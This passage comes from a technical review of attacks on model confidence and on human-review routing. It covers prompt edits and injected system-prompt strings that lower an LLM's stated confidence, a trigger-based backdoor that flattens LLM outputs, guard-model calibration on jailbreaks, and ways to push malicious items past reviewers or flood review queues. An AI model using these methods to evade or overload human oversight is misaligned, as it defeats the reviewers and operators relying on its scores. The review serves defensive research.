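Token probability fell below chance on all four models, though it scored only 0.52 to 0.63 before the attack. The probes withstood the attack on two models, and the researchers could not explain why. Model size, answer length and the strength of the original signal did not predict which models resisted. The search may have been harder on those two, where it had to reject 12 and 16 candidate pictures per attempt because the answer changed, compared with 10 and 8 on the models where the probes failed. Four models are too few to settle this, and a better search might still defeat the probes that resisted.

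The attack needs white-box access and does not transfer between models, so it mainly threatens systems built on models whose parameters anyone can download. Operators can get some protection by re-saving uploaded pictures as compressed JPEGs. Compression at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attack could move a score by between a quarter and two-thirds. A few of the attack's changes to the pictures are visible on close inspection.

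The largest gap is in scores based on agreement between sampled answers, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack. Every readout in the main results uses a single answer. Carlini and Wagner's experience with dropout suggests that an attacker might raise the probability of one answer until it appears in nearly every sample.

### Attacks through the text of the prompt

Text attackers cannot make tiny changes to pixels, but they can swap words or add instructions. Obadinma and Zhu did this in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, which targets the confidence a model states in words. They need neither gradients nor token probabilities, because the stated number itself tells them whether a change has worked. If C is the stated confidence in the response to an altered question X̂, the attack solves

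minimise C(X̂) such that similarity(X, X̂) > τ

where τ sets how close the altered question must stay to the original. One version deletes each word in turn to find those that affect the confidence most, then replaces them with synonyms. Another tries random substitutions, swaps and deletions.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on three sets of general, medical and reasoning questions. On average, the synonym attack lowered stated confidence on 29% of questions, by 18.5 points where it worked. The random edits lowered it on 42.5%, by 17.6 points. The synonym attack also changed 22% of the answers that had been right, and the random edits changed 42%. Deleting a word can alter a question's meaning, so some of the new answers may be reasonable responses to a different question.

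The synonym attack's success rate depends heavily on how the operator asks for the confidence. In the published results, averaged over both models and all three sets, the attack worked on about 10% of questions when the prompt asked only for an answer and a number, and on about 53% when it asked for a confidence at every step of the reasoning. Each extra number may give the attacker another target. When the stated confidence was averaged over several sampled answers, the attack still worked on 42.5% of questions. That figure may include some noise, since a fresh set of random samples will sometimes have a lower average without any attack.

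Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions at once. They started from combinations of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, then repeatedly kept the best strings, spliced them together and replaced some words at random. An attacker who gets such a string into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, affects every question users ask afterwards. Across all their methods, the largest fall in average confidence was 30%, and most of the defences they tried either didn't help or made matters worse.

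All of these are underconfidence attacks. Bakman and colleagues instead tried to raise confidence by starting each prompt with an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation. This made many of the 19 scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on trivia and maths questions. Probability-based scores worsened most on GPT-4o-mini, while agreement-based scores were less affected. The attack was mild because it used the same instruction for every question and did not search for wording that would make a particular wrong answer look certain. The results for agreement-based scores are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how those scores would perform against an adaptive attacker.

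Robustness to accidental noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker, in text as well as in images. Bakman and colleagues found that one or two random typos barely affected most scores. Obadinma and Zhu found that typos lowered confidence on many questions, but they kept trying new typos, often about 25 times, to find some that lowered it. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

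### A backdoor that makes the model unsure

An attacker who can train the model can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger chosen in advance, instead of searching for a new change each time. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty is Fragile*. (They are a different group from the one that studied clean-label poisoning.) When the trigger appears in a multiple-choice question, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options but still ranks its original answer first.

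They first recorded the model's own answers to 2,000 questions, then added the trigger to half of the questions and fine-tuned the model to minimise

λ · KL(even spread, output on triggered questions) + CE(output, original answer)

The first term flattens the probabilities when the trigger is present, and the second keeps the original answer the most probable. With six options, an even spread gives each a probability of 0.167. An answer at 0.18 with the others at 0.164 would still be the most probable, but almost any gate would reject it.

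The trigger could be a short inserted string, a small change in phrasing such as "The answer is" instead of "Answer:", or a prompt rewritten in Shakespearean style. With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. An attack counted as successful if it increased uncertainty by any amount. Uncertainty was measured both by entropy and by how many options a statistical test could not rule out, and the reported figure is the lower of the two success rates. These rates do not measure how many answers would have crossed a particular threshold.

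The backdoor also worked on medical questions that were not in the training data, though on Mistral-7B the success rate fell to 57.2%. Zeng and colleagues tested defences on Mistral-7B. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and a filter that removes out-of-place words left it at 98%. Deleting the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

As tested, this is another underconfidence attack. A company could use it to make a rival's product look unreliable on chosen topics, for example by releasing a fine-tuned copy of an open model. But the method does not require the target to be an even spread. Although Zeng and colleagues did not test this, an attacker could instead use a distribution that puts 99% on the model's own answer, right or wrong. The trigger would then help wrong answers pass a confidence gate.

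### Content-moderation classifiers

Many operators screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs with a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or harmful. The system can use the guard model's confidence to block a message, allow it or send it to a human moderator. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the calibration of nine such models on twelve benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was markedly less accurate on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Their reliability also varied with which chatbot had written the text.

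Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both improved calibration. Contextual calibration is useful when an operator has no labelled examples for fitting a temperature. Neither method changes the guard model, and applying a single temperature doesn't change the ranking of a two-class detector's scores.

These measurements show that a guard model's stated probabilities are a poor basis for a threshold, especially on hostile prompts. The jailbreaks targeted the chatbot's behaviour, not the guard's confidence, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could make the guard confidently label a harmful message "safe".

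## What a confidence attack does to human review

An invented example shows how changing a detector's scores changes what reviewers catch. The detector screens 100,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. It blocks 850 of the malicious items, sends 120 to review and lets 30 pass. The review queue holds 2,000 items, so the other 1,880 are harmless. Reviewers catch 90% of the malicious items they examine, so they stop 108 and miss 12. Those 12 and the 30 that the detector let pass add up to 42 malicious items that get through each day.

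An attacker now alters 100 of the 120 items in review so that the detector labels them benign with high confidence. Those 100 skip the queue, which brings the number passing the gate to 130. Reviewers see the remaining 20 and miss 2. In total, 132 items get through, more than three times as many as before. The queue shrinks 5%, from 2,000 to 1,900.

### Why the usual figures miss it

If the detector had already labelled those 100 items benign, but with too little confidence to pass the gate, its accuracy does not change. If the attack also flipped their labels, accuracy falls by 100 in 100,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. Queue length is not a much better warning sign. Even if doubtful items arrived at random, the queue would vary by about 45 from day to day, and real traffic usually varies more than that.

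The number of malicious items that reviewers find is a much better signal, since it drops from 108 a day to 18. But the operator could read the drop as good news, because reviewers would also find fewer if attackers had given up. And the signal disappears if the attacker sends 100 additional items instead of converting existing ones. Reviewers then still find 108 a day in a queue of 2,000, and 142 malicious items get through.

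Checking a random sample of accepted items would detect both versions, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 1,000 contains 0.3 malicious items on average before the attack and 1.3 after it. Checking that many would take half the reviewers' day, and even after the attack, the sample would have about a one-in-four chance of containing no malicious items.

In the vision-language experiments, the gate's coverage more than doubled, which was a clearer warning sign, but the attacker had altered every picture. In this example, the attacker alters one item in a thousand.

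### Flooding the reviewers

The opposite attack makes harmless items look doubtful. Suppose the reviewers can examine 2,000 items a day and an attacker pushes another 2,000 harmless ones into the queue. The damage depends on what the operator does with the items nobody has time for. If P malicious items pass the gate, R go to review, reviewers examine a share s of the queue and catch a share c of what they examine, and the operator releases the rest, then

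malicious items that get through = P + R · (1 − s · c)

If reviewers examine half the queue, 30 + 120 × 0.55 = 96 malicious items get through. If they rush through all 4,000 items and their catch rate falls to 60%, 78 get through. If the operator holds every unexamined item, no extra malicious items get through, but the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. After five days, a new item waits another five days for review.

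| Situation | Malicious, past the gate | Malicious, not caught in review | Total through | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 30 | 12 | 42 | 2,000 |
| 100 malicious items made to look safe | 130 | 2 | 132 | 1,900 |
| 2,000 harmless items made to look doubtful, unexamined items released | 30 | 66 | 96 | 4,000 |
| 100 malicious items made to look safe, 100 harmless ones made to look doubtful | 130 | 2 | 132 | 2,000 |

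Flooding the review queue carries little risk for the attacker, since a reviewer who opens one of the added items finds nothing wrong with it. In the tests by Obadinma and colleagues, lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. But reviewers will notice if their queue doubles.

An attacker who combines the two attacks can avoid that by keeping the queue at its usual length. In the last row of the table, 100 harmless items replace the 100 malicious ones that left. A cruder combination floods the queue with so many cases that the operator may lower the confidence threshold for automatic acceptance, which makes the overconfidence attack easier. In the linear malware detector, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 more than halved the change the attacker needed.

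### Learning to defer

A confidence gate uses only the model's confidence, so it will send a doubtful case to a person even if people do worse than the model on such cases. Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a trained rule that also accounts for the expert's strengths. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, a function that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data include samples of the expert's past decisions, so the rule can adapt to that expert.

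With several experts, training tries to minimise a deferral loss, which is the cost of whichever agent (the model or one of the experts) gets the case:

deferral loss = Σⱼ cⱼ · [1 if the rule picks agent j, otherwise 0]

The cost cⱼ is usually 1 if agent j is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus a fee if j is an expert. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on a scan, a radiologist has a 10% chance, and the fee is 0.05. Deferring costs 0.15 on average and keeping the case costs 0.30, so the rule should defer. If the radiologist's chance of error were 28%, deferring would cost 0.33, so the rule should keep the case even though the model is unsure.

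A deferral rule with several experts divides the work better than a gate, which only decides whether a person reviews an input. But it also gives an attacker more control, because the attacker can choose who reviews the input as well as whether anyone does.

### Attacks on the choice of expert

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked systems in which the model and experts are fixed beforehand and only the rejector r learns. Their untargeted attack pushes each case away from the agent best suited to it:

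maximise Σⱼ τⱼ · Φ(r, x′, j), with x′ within the budget around x

Here Φ is a smooth loss that is large when the rejector does not favour agent j, and τⱼ is the combined cost of all the other agents. If the first expert is right about a case while the model and the second expert are wrong, their costs are 0, 1 and 1, so τ is 2 for the first expert and 1 for each of the others. The attacker therefore gains most by steering the case away from the first expert, the only agent that would get it right.

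The targeted attack minimises Φ for one chosen agent, which sends the case to that agent. An attacker might choose the weakest expert or a partner who charges for every case. They could also use the attack to overload one specialist.

The main test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. Each had a 94% chance of being right on its assigned classes and guessed on the rest. The first covered 58 of the 100 classes, the second 47 and the third only 5. The table compares a standard deferral system with SARD, the defence that Montreuil and colleagues propose. All values are percentages.

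| | No attack | Untargeted | Sent to the model | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 | Sent to expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of that agent alone | – | – | 61.0 | 53.9 | 45.1 | 5.8 |
| Standard system | 72.8 | 17.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

Under three of the four targeted attacks, the standard system was almost exactly as accurate as the agent the attacker had chosen, as it would be if nearly every case went to that agent. The remaining attack was less successful at sending cases to its target, the third expert, who knew five classes. If the cases that escaped the attack had the usual 72.8% accuracy, about 89% of all cases went to that expert.

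Sending cases to the weakest expert did more damage than the untargeted attack (13.4% against 17.2%). An untargeted attacker could also send cases to that expert, so the untargeted attack's search missed the worst case, and 17.2% overstates how well the standard system withstands attack.

These tests score each agent on its answer to the original image, so all the measured damage comes from misrouting. This is reasonable for a human expert, who would probably not notice the change. But it may understate the model's errors, because the model would receive the altered image and might well get it wrong.

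### The proposed remedy

SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral) trains the rejector so that a small change to the input cannot move its scores very far. For each agent j, the training loss is

Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · max over x′ of ‖ gaps(x′, j) − gaps(x, j) ‖₂

where gaps(x, j) lists how far agent j's score is above or below each other agent's. The first term teaches the rejector to choose well on unaltered inputs, with ρ scaling the scores. For the second, training runs PGD to find the change that moves the gaps most, and ν sets how heavily to penalise the movement. If the model leads an expert by 0.5 and an altered image puts it 0.5 behind, the gap has moved by 1, which adds ν to the loss. SARD then weights each agent's loss by τⱼ and adds them up.

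Montreuil and colleagues also prove that their underlying loss is consistent. Roughly, if the main model is close to the best available, training that brings this loss close to its minimum also brings the worst-case deferral loss close to its own minimum. This guarantee applies to the training objective and does not limit how often an attack will succeed against the finished system.

On CIFAR-100, SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points without an attack and raises it by 3.7 to 51.4 points under attack. But a system that never deferred would score 61.0% with or without an attack, because the attacks affect only the rejector. Against the untargeted attack, SARD scores 11 points below that.

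Results were similar for object detection. On PASCAL VOC photographs, with one expert for animals and another for vehicles, the untargeted attack cut the standard system's mean average precision from 44.4 to 9.7. SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and between 39.0 and 39.7 with one. The main model alone scores 39.5, so under attack SARD mostly keeps deferral from doing harm but loses the benefit of the experts. SARD did better on Californian house prices, where its typical error stayed at 0.17 to 0.18 under every attack, compared with 0.27 for the model alone. The standard system's error rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41.

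### When one network predicts and defers

In a one-stage system, a single network has an output for each class and another for each expert, and the largest output determines whether the system predicts a class or defers to an expert. Altering one input can therefore change the answer, the routing or both. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked such systems with a budget of 8/255 and extended the defence to them.

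| Accuracy, % | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted at a random output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| DermaMNIST, standard | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| DermaMNIST, defended | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |

The defence works on DermaMNIST with little downside. But the results are weaker evidence about misrouting than they appear. The CIFAR-10 network has ten class outputs and three expert outputs, so most random targets are wrong labels, and much of the damage to the standard system is probably ordinary misclassification.

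Training also takes much more computing, because it runs a separate attack for every output. With DermaMNIST's ten outputs and ten PGD steps per attack, each pass through the data would take 101 times the usual amount.

The experts in both studies were other networks or random processes with fixed error rates, not people. A dermatologist who receives a case outside their specialty can pass it on, and one who receives three times as many cases as usual may get tired and make more mistakes. The experiments measure where cases go under attack, but they don't account for either response.

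### What reviewers do with the number

Many review tools show the detector's confidence next to the case, so an attack can affect the reviewer's judgement as well as the routing. Suppose the gate accepts files that score at least 0.95 for "benign", and an attacker raises a malicious file's score only to 0.90. The file still goes to review, but the reviewer sees that the detector is 90% confident it is benign.

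In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose between it and a model's. Those who saw the model's confidence score switched to its answer more often than those who did not. The difference came almost entirely from cases where the score was above 80%. When it was below 60%, participants who saw it seemed to trust the model slightly less.

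This is sensible when the scores are accurate, as they were in this experiment, but seeing the scores did not make participants' final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the model did not help participants find a better answer. The same may be true of a review queue of the detector's hardest cases. Accurate scores would then help reviewers little, but falsely high ones could still mislead them.

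In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who worked with a miscalibrated model struggled to notice that its confidence scores were wrong, and they trusted it about as much as others trusted a well-calibrated one. Overconfident scores led them to accept advice they should have rejected, and underconfident scores led them to reject advice they should have accepted. Both kinds of miscalibration worsened the joint results of the person and the model.

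Feedback changes this. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right. The questions were about invented facts, so participants had to rely mostly on the system's stated confidence. After each bet, they learned whether the answer was right. One group saw 60 answers with reasonable confidence scores. Two other groups saw five answers with misleading scores after the first ten. In one group, these were wrong answers with confidence of 70% to 100%, and in the other, right answers with confidence of 10% to 40%.

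After the five confident errors, the average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and participants judged the system correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less, but they cut later earnings almost as much. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after these answers, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. In a further test, nine confident errors lowered the share of correct judgements to 72% at first. The share recovered to 84% towards the end, while bets stayed about a cent below the control group's.

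An attack's effect on reviewers depends heavily on whether they learn the truth about the items. In the invented example, nobody tells them about the 132 malicious items that got through, so they have no reason to trust high scores less. In a flood, however, reviewers open one low-scoring item after another and find it harmless, so they could learn to disregard low scores. They would then be more likely to miss malicious items with low scores. This extrapolates from a betting game, but the fall in earnings after only five misleading answers makes it plausible.

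*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), however, describes an earlier study in which overstating the model's confidence improved people's final decisions. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because that study did not follow the effects over time. Raising all scores somewhat can help when people tend to ignore good advice, because most of the advice is right. But an attacker raises the scores of wrong answers in particular, so the finding offers little reassurance about attacks.

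Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing the detector's may not be enough, because participants in the census experiment answered first and still switched. Using the score for routing but hiding it from reviewers would be a stronger precaution. Reviewers would lose the information in an unmanipulated score, but judging by the census results, that loss might be small.

### Evidence from working systems

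In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a video game to malicious programs made Cylance's commercial antivirus software, which scores files with machine learning, rate many of them as safe. The added text did not change what the programs did. Cylance acknowledged the problem and issued a fix. The case is good evidence that an attacker can move a deployed detector's score far enough to change its decision, but it does not show how a confidence attack affects a team of reviewers.

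Obadinma and colleagues list other areas where distorted scores could do harm, including medical imaging, screening calls to child-abuse hotlines and detecting anomalous behaviour on computer systems. They did not test any of these, and measured only the scores.

The evidence linking altered scores to human mistakes therefore comes from two separate sets of experiments. The deferral studies attack the routing with simulated experts, while the user studies test real people without an attack. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the change in human error from a different study would not give a trustworthy estimate, because participants in the census and betting experiments spent about half an hour or less on unfamiliar tasks, whereas reviewers do the same work every day.

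An operator could measure the whole chain by slipping harmless test items with known correct answers into normal traffic, altering some of them to raise or lower their scores, and recording which items reach a reviewer and what the reviewer decides. Comparing altered and unaltered copies of the same item, shown to different reviewers, would separate errors caused by routing from errors caused by the displayed score.

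## Training defences and what they cost

If attackers can manipulate a detector's confidence scores, its operator can correct the scores after training or train the detector differently. Correcting the scores takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't work against these attacks.

### Why recalibration cannot undo an attack

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number T. For a two-class detector with logit z, the confidence becomes

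1 / (1 + exp(−|z| / T))

This rises with |z| for every T, so scaling doesn't change how the files rank. AUROC, AURC and the set of files the gate accepts at any given coverage therefore stay the same.

In the linear malware example, the attack moved a malicious file's score from −0.4 to −2.4. The table compares it with an unaltered harmless file, which scored −2.3.

| File | Logit | Confidence in "benign", T = 1 | Confidence in "benign", T = 2 |
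|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, altered | −2.4 | 0.917 | 0.769 |
| Harmless, unaltered | −2.3 | 0.909 | 0.760 |

With a threshold of 0.9, setting T to 2 sends both files to review. Raising the threshold to 0.988 without scaling has the same effect and reduces coverage by the same amount. If the operator keeps T at 2 but lowers the threshold to 0.75 to restore coverage, the gate is identical to the original and accepts both files.

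With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how some inputs rank by confidence. Logits of (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.787 and logits of (1.2, 0, −5) give 0.767, but at T = 10 the first input's top probability is 0.379 and the second's is 0.412. The new ranking still depends only on the logits, which don't record whether someone altered the input.

Refitting the correction on traffic that contains attacks doesn't solve this either. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 files a confidence of 0.917. It labels 91.7% of the 900 unaltered files correctly and all 100 altered files incorrectly. Its accuracy at that score is 82.5%, so a refitted score of 0.825 is calibrated. A gate at 0.9 now sends all 1,000 files to review, including the 825 with the right label. If the attacker stops, or doubles the number of altered files, the correction is wrong again.

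### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training changes the network itself. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, each training step runs PGD to find a harmful change to every image in the batch, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered images:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over changes δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The loss concerns the label, but the procedure also lowers confidence. In their 2024 study of adversarial training, Ledda and colleagues explain why for two classes. If the true probability of the first class is p, and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, training settles at

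output = p − β · (2p − 1)

For p = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the output is 0.74, compared with 0.9 under ordinary training. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a stable balance between attacker and network. Ledda and colleagues offer it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their wrong answers. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, but the confidence of the adversarially trained ones still helped separate right answers from wrong.

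The calibration errors in that study are harder to interpret. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. A network with confidence near 1 would have to mislabel two images in three to reach an ECE of 0.67, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually label more than nine in ten correctly. The values may be so high because the paper's general formula has versions that give extra weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. The difference between the two groups is credible, but the values are not comparable with ECEs in other studies.

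Lower confidence did not always make the scores better at separating correct answers from mistakes. Scores from both kinds of network did this about equally well on unaltered CIFAR images and under Square Attack, which Grabinski and colleagues used as an attack not included in training. They suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to gradient attacks like those used in their training. Both test attacks aimed to change the label, so the results don't show how these networks handle an attacker who wants high confidence.

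### Does it protect the uncertainty estimate?

Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave little protection against ACE, but Ledda and colleagues argue that it protects uncertainty estimates well enough to make special defences unnecessary.

One study attacked 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with 150 PGD steps, once to lower the entropy of each prediction and once to raise it. The difference between the two entropies is the image's uncertainty span, the range within which an attacker can place the score. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 networks, where the maximum possible is 2.30. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it was between 1.35 and 2.27, where the maximum is 6.91. After the attack that lowers entropy, ten of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and four of the eight ImageNet networks were still not overconfident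 on average. The worst of the others had an average confidence 28 percentage points above its accuracy.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The study didn't attack ordinary networks under the same conditions, so it didn't measure how much adversarial training narrows the span. It also relies partly on the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which can shrink under attack. One CIFAR-10 network went from 14 points underconfident to a gap of zero, so the attack appeared to improve it.

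Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict with ACE:

| | ACE | Ledda and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | down for right answers, up for wrong ones | both directions for every image |
| White-box budget on ImageNet | up to 0.005 in the main tests, about 1.3/255 | 4/255 |
| Main measure | ranking of right above wrong answers (AURC) | range of reachable entropy, signed calibration error |

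ACE used the smaller attack budget, so attack size cannot explain why it found less protection. The choice of measure is a better explanation. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.9, and an attacker can move each by 0.2 in either direction. Each entropy then has a span of only 0.4, close to the best values on CIFAR-10. But the attacker can raise the right answers to 0.8 and lower the wrong ones to 0.7, which reverses the ranking. A narrow span protects a gate only if it is small relative to the entropy gap between right and wrong answers, and adversarial training may shrink that gap too.

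Ledda and colleagues also argue that if a network's entropy starts higher, it is harder for an attacker to lower it to any given value. This helps if the operator keeps the old network's threshold. Most of the advantage is lost if the operator resets the threshold on the new network's scores to keep the same coverage.

Ledda and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to look familiar to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The attack raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 57% to 73% in one network and from 70% to 100% in another. The second network kept 63.9% accuracy under label-changing attacks but had the widest uncertainty span of all 15 networks, while a network with only 52.5% accuracy had one of the narrowest. A high place on a robustness leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how well a confidence gate will resist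 attack.

The benchmark by Sournac and colleagues supports this. They trained networks with six adversarial training methods under the same conditions and measured AUGRC, the error measure of Traub and colleagues, here multiplied by 100. A recent method, IKL-AT, had higher average accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). With three of the stronger methods, an operator who tolerated 5% errors on attacked images could accept only 18% to 26% of them.

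### Training the network to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training asks for the right label with high confidence everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, asked instead for confidence that drops as the image moves away from the original, so that a gate can reject the altered version. Their training attack looks for the most confident wrong answer within the budget:

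maximise over δ the highest probability of any class other than y

The network then learns a target that mixes the right label with an even spread over the K classes:

target = λ · (all probability on the right class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, largest pixel change / ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability of the right class is 1 for the original image. If the largest pixel change is a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target falls to 0.41. At half the budget, the target is about 0.10, which is an even spread across the ten classes. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images, which keeps the network confident on those. The researchers hoped the network would stay unsure beyond the training budget, since an even spread is easier to extend to unfamiliar inputs than a confident label.

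They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly labelled clean images, then ran up to seven attacks, most of which maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most confident result for each image. Their robust error counts only images that can pass the gate:

robust error = (images with a wrong version that passes) / (images with any version that passes)

The table gives this error in percent. "Total change" limits the combined size of all pixel changes to 2, and "border" lets the attacker repaint a frame three pixels wide. The networks were not trained on either attack.

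| Data and training | No attack | Pixel budget 0.03 (trained on) | Pixel budget 0.06 | Total change | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ordinary | 2.6 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 78.7 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 33.6 |
| House numbers, confidence-calibrated | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 78.7 |
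| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 66.1 |

On images of house numbers, the method beats ordinary adversarial training on every measure. On CIFAR-10, it avoids the usual loss of accuracy on clean images and is much more robust to kinds of change it wasn't trained on, but slightly less robust to the attack it was trained on. Under that attack, about two-thirds of the images that could pass the gate could do so with a wrong label. Another group's network, with about ten times as many parameters and a different form of adversarial training, had a robust error of 43.5% under the same attack.

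The measured error depended heavily on how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks. On house numbers, the error of Stutz and colleagues' network was 23.6% under the best single attack and 39.1% in the worst case over all attacks and restarts. For the adversarially trained network, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack. It also means individual searches often missed a successful attack, so an attacker with more time or a better method might push the error above 39.1%.

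The robust error also counts every referral to review as a success, so it doesn't measure the burden on reviewers. An attacker who wants to flood them could alter sound images slightly, which should make a network trained this way lose confidence. Its target confidence at a tenth of the perturbation budget is 0.41, well below most thresholds. In a system with few reviewers, the method may replace confident errors with a backlog of reviews.

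### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, calibration attack adversarial training, trains the network on images from the maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. This targets the ranking more directly than ordinary adversarial training. But late in training, a network gets nearly all its training images right. If it is right on 99 images in 100, 99 of the 100 attacks lower confidence and only one raises it. The network may therefore learn much more about underconfidence attacks than about overconfidence attacks.

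The second defence, compression scaling, moves low confidence scores into a higher range without changing the network. This makes sense for an accurate classifier under an underconfidence attack, because most of its low scores then belong to right answers. It does little about wrong answers that already have high scores, and it can raise other wrong answers above the threshold along with the right ones.

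A simple version of such a mapping shows the problem:

new score = 0.84 + 0.16 · old score

An attack on a classifier with 88.1% accuracy might give every right answer a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one a confidence of 1, for an ECE of 0.56. After the mapping, right answers score 0.92 and wrong ones still score 1. All of them now fall in the same confidence bin, with an average confidence of 0.93, so the ECE drops to 0.05. The AUROC stays at 0. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 accepted only wrong answers before the mapping and accepts every answer after it. No mapping that preserves the order of the scores can raise the AUROC, and temperature scaling has the same limit for two classes.

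### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues designed their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), to improve both robustness and the ranking of uncertain answers. The network outputs one evidence value αₖ per class, as in the Dirichlet models, and training minimises

evidential loss on the clean image + β · D( ln α(x), ln α(x′) )

The first term rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the wrong ones. In the second term, D measures how much the evidence for the altered image x′ differs from the evidence for the original, and β sets the weight of that difference. PGD searches for the x′ that maximises the difference.

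Taking logarithms makes D respond to relative changes in the evidence. Evidence of (18, 2) gives the first class a probability of 0.9. If an attack can change each logarithm by at most 0.2, that probability stays between 0.858 and 0.931. Training discourages larger changes but doesn't rule them out.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the simplest data augmentation. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks designed to change the label, used here with a budget of 8/255. TRADES-AWP is another strong earlier method.

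| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.20 | 10.70 |

EV-AT has the best AUGRC in both conditions, but its accuracy under attack is slightly lower than that of the two strongest alternatives. On CIFAR-100 with the same augmentation, it does worse than IKL-AT under attack in both accuracy (27.8% vs. 30.8%) and AUGRC (26.3 vs. 24.6).

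EV-AT's lead also shrinks when every method uses the same rejection score. With the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the score and 100 PGD steps, EV-AT's AUGRC on CIFAR-10 was 13.14 under one augmentation, against 13.41 for TRADES-AWP. Under another, it was 13.16 against 13.28, and the TRADES-AWP result had a standard deviation of 1.90 across three training runs. EV-AT's AUGRC on clean images rose from 2.64 in the main results to 2.85 with this score, while the other methods' values didn't change, so the main results seem to use a different score for EV-AT, although the paper defines its rejection score as this same entropy. EV-AT still had the best average over clean and attacked images.

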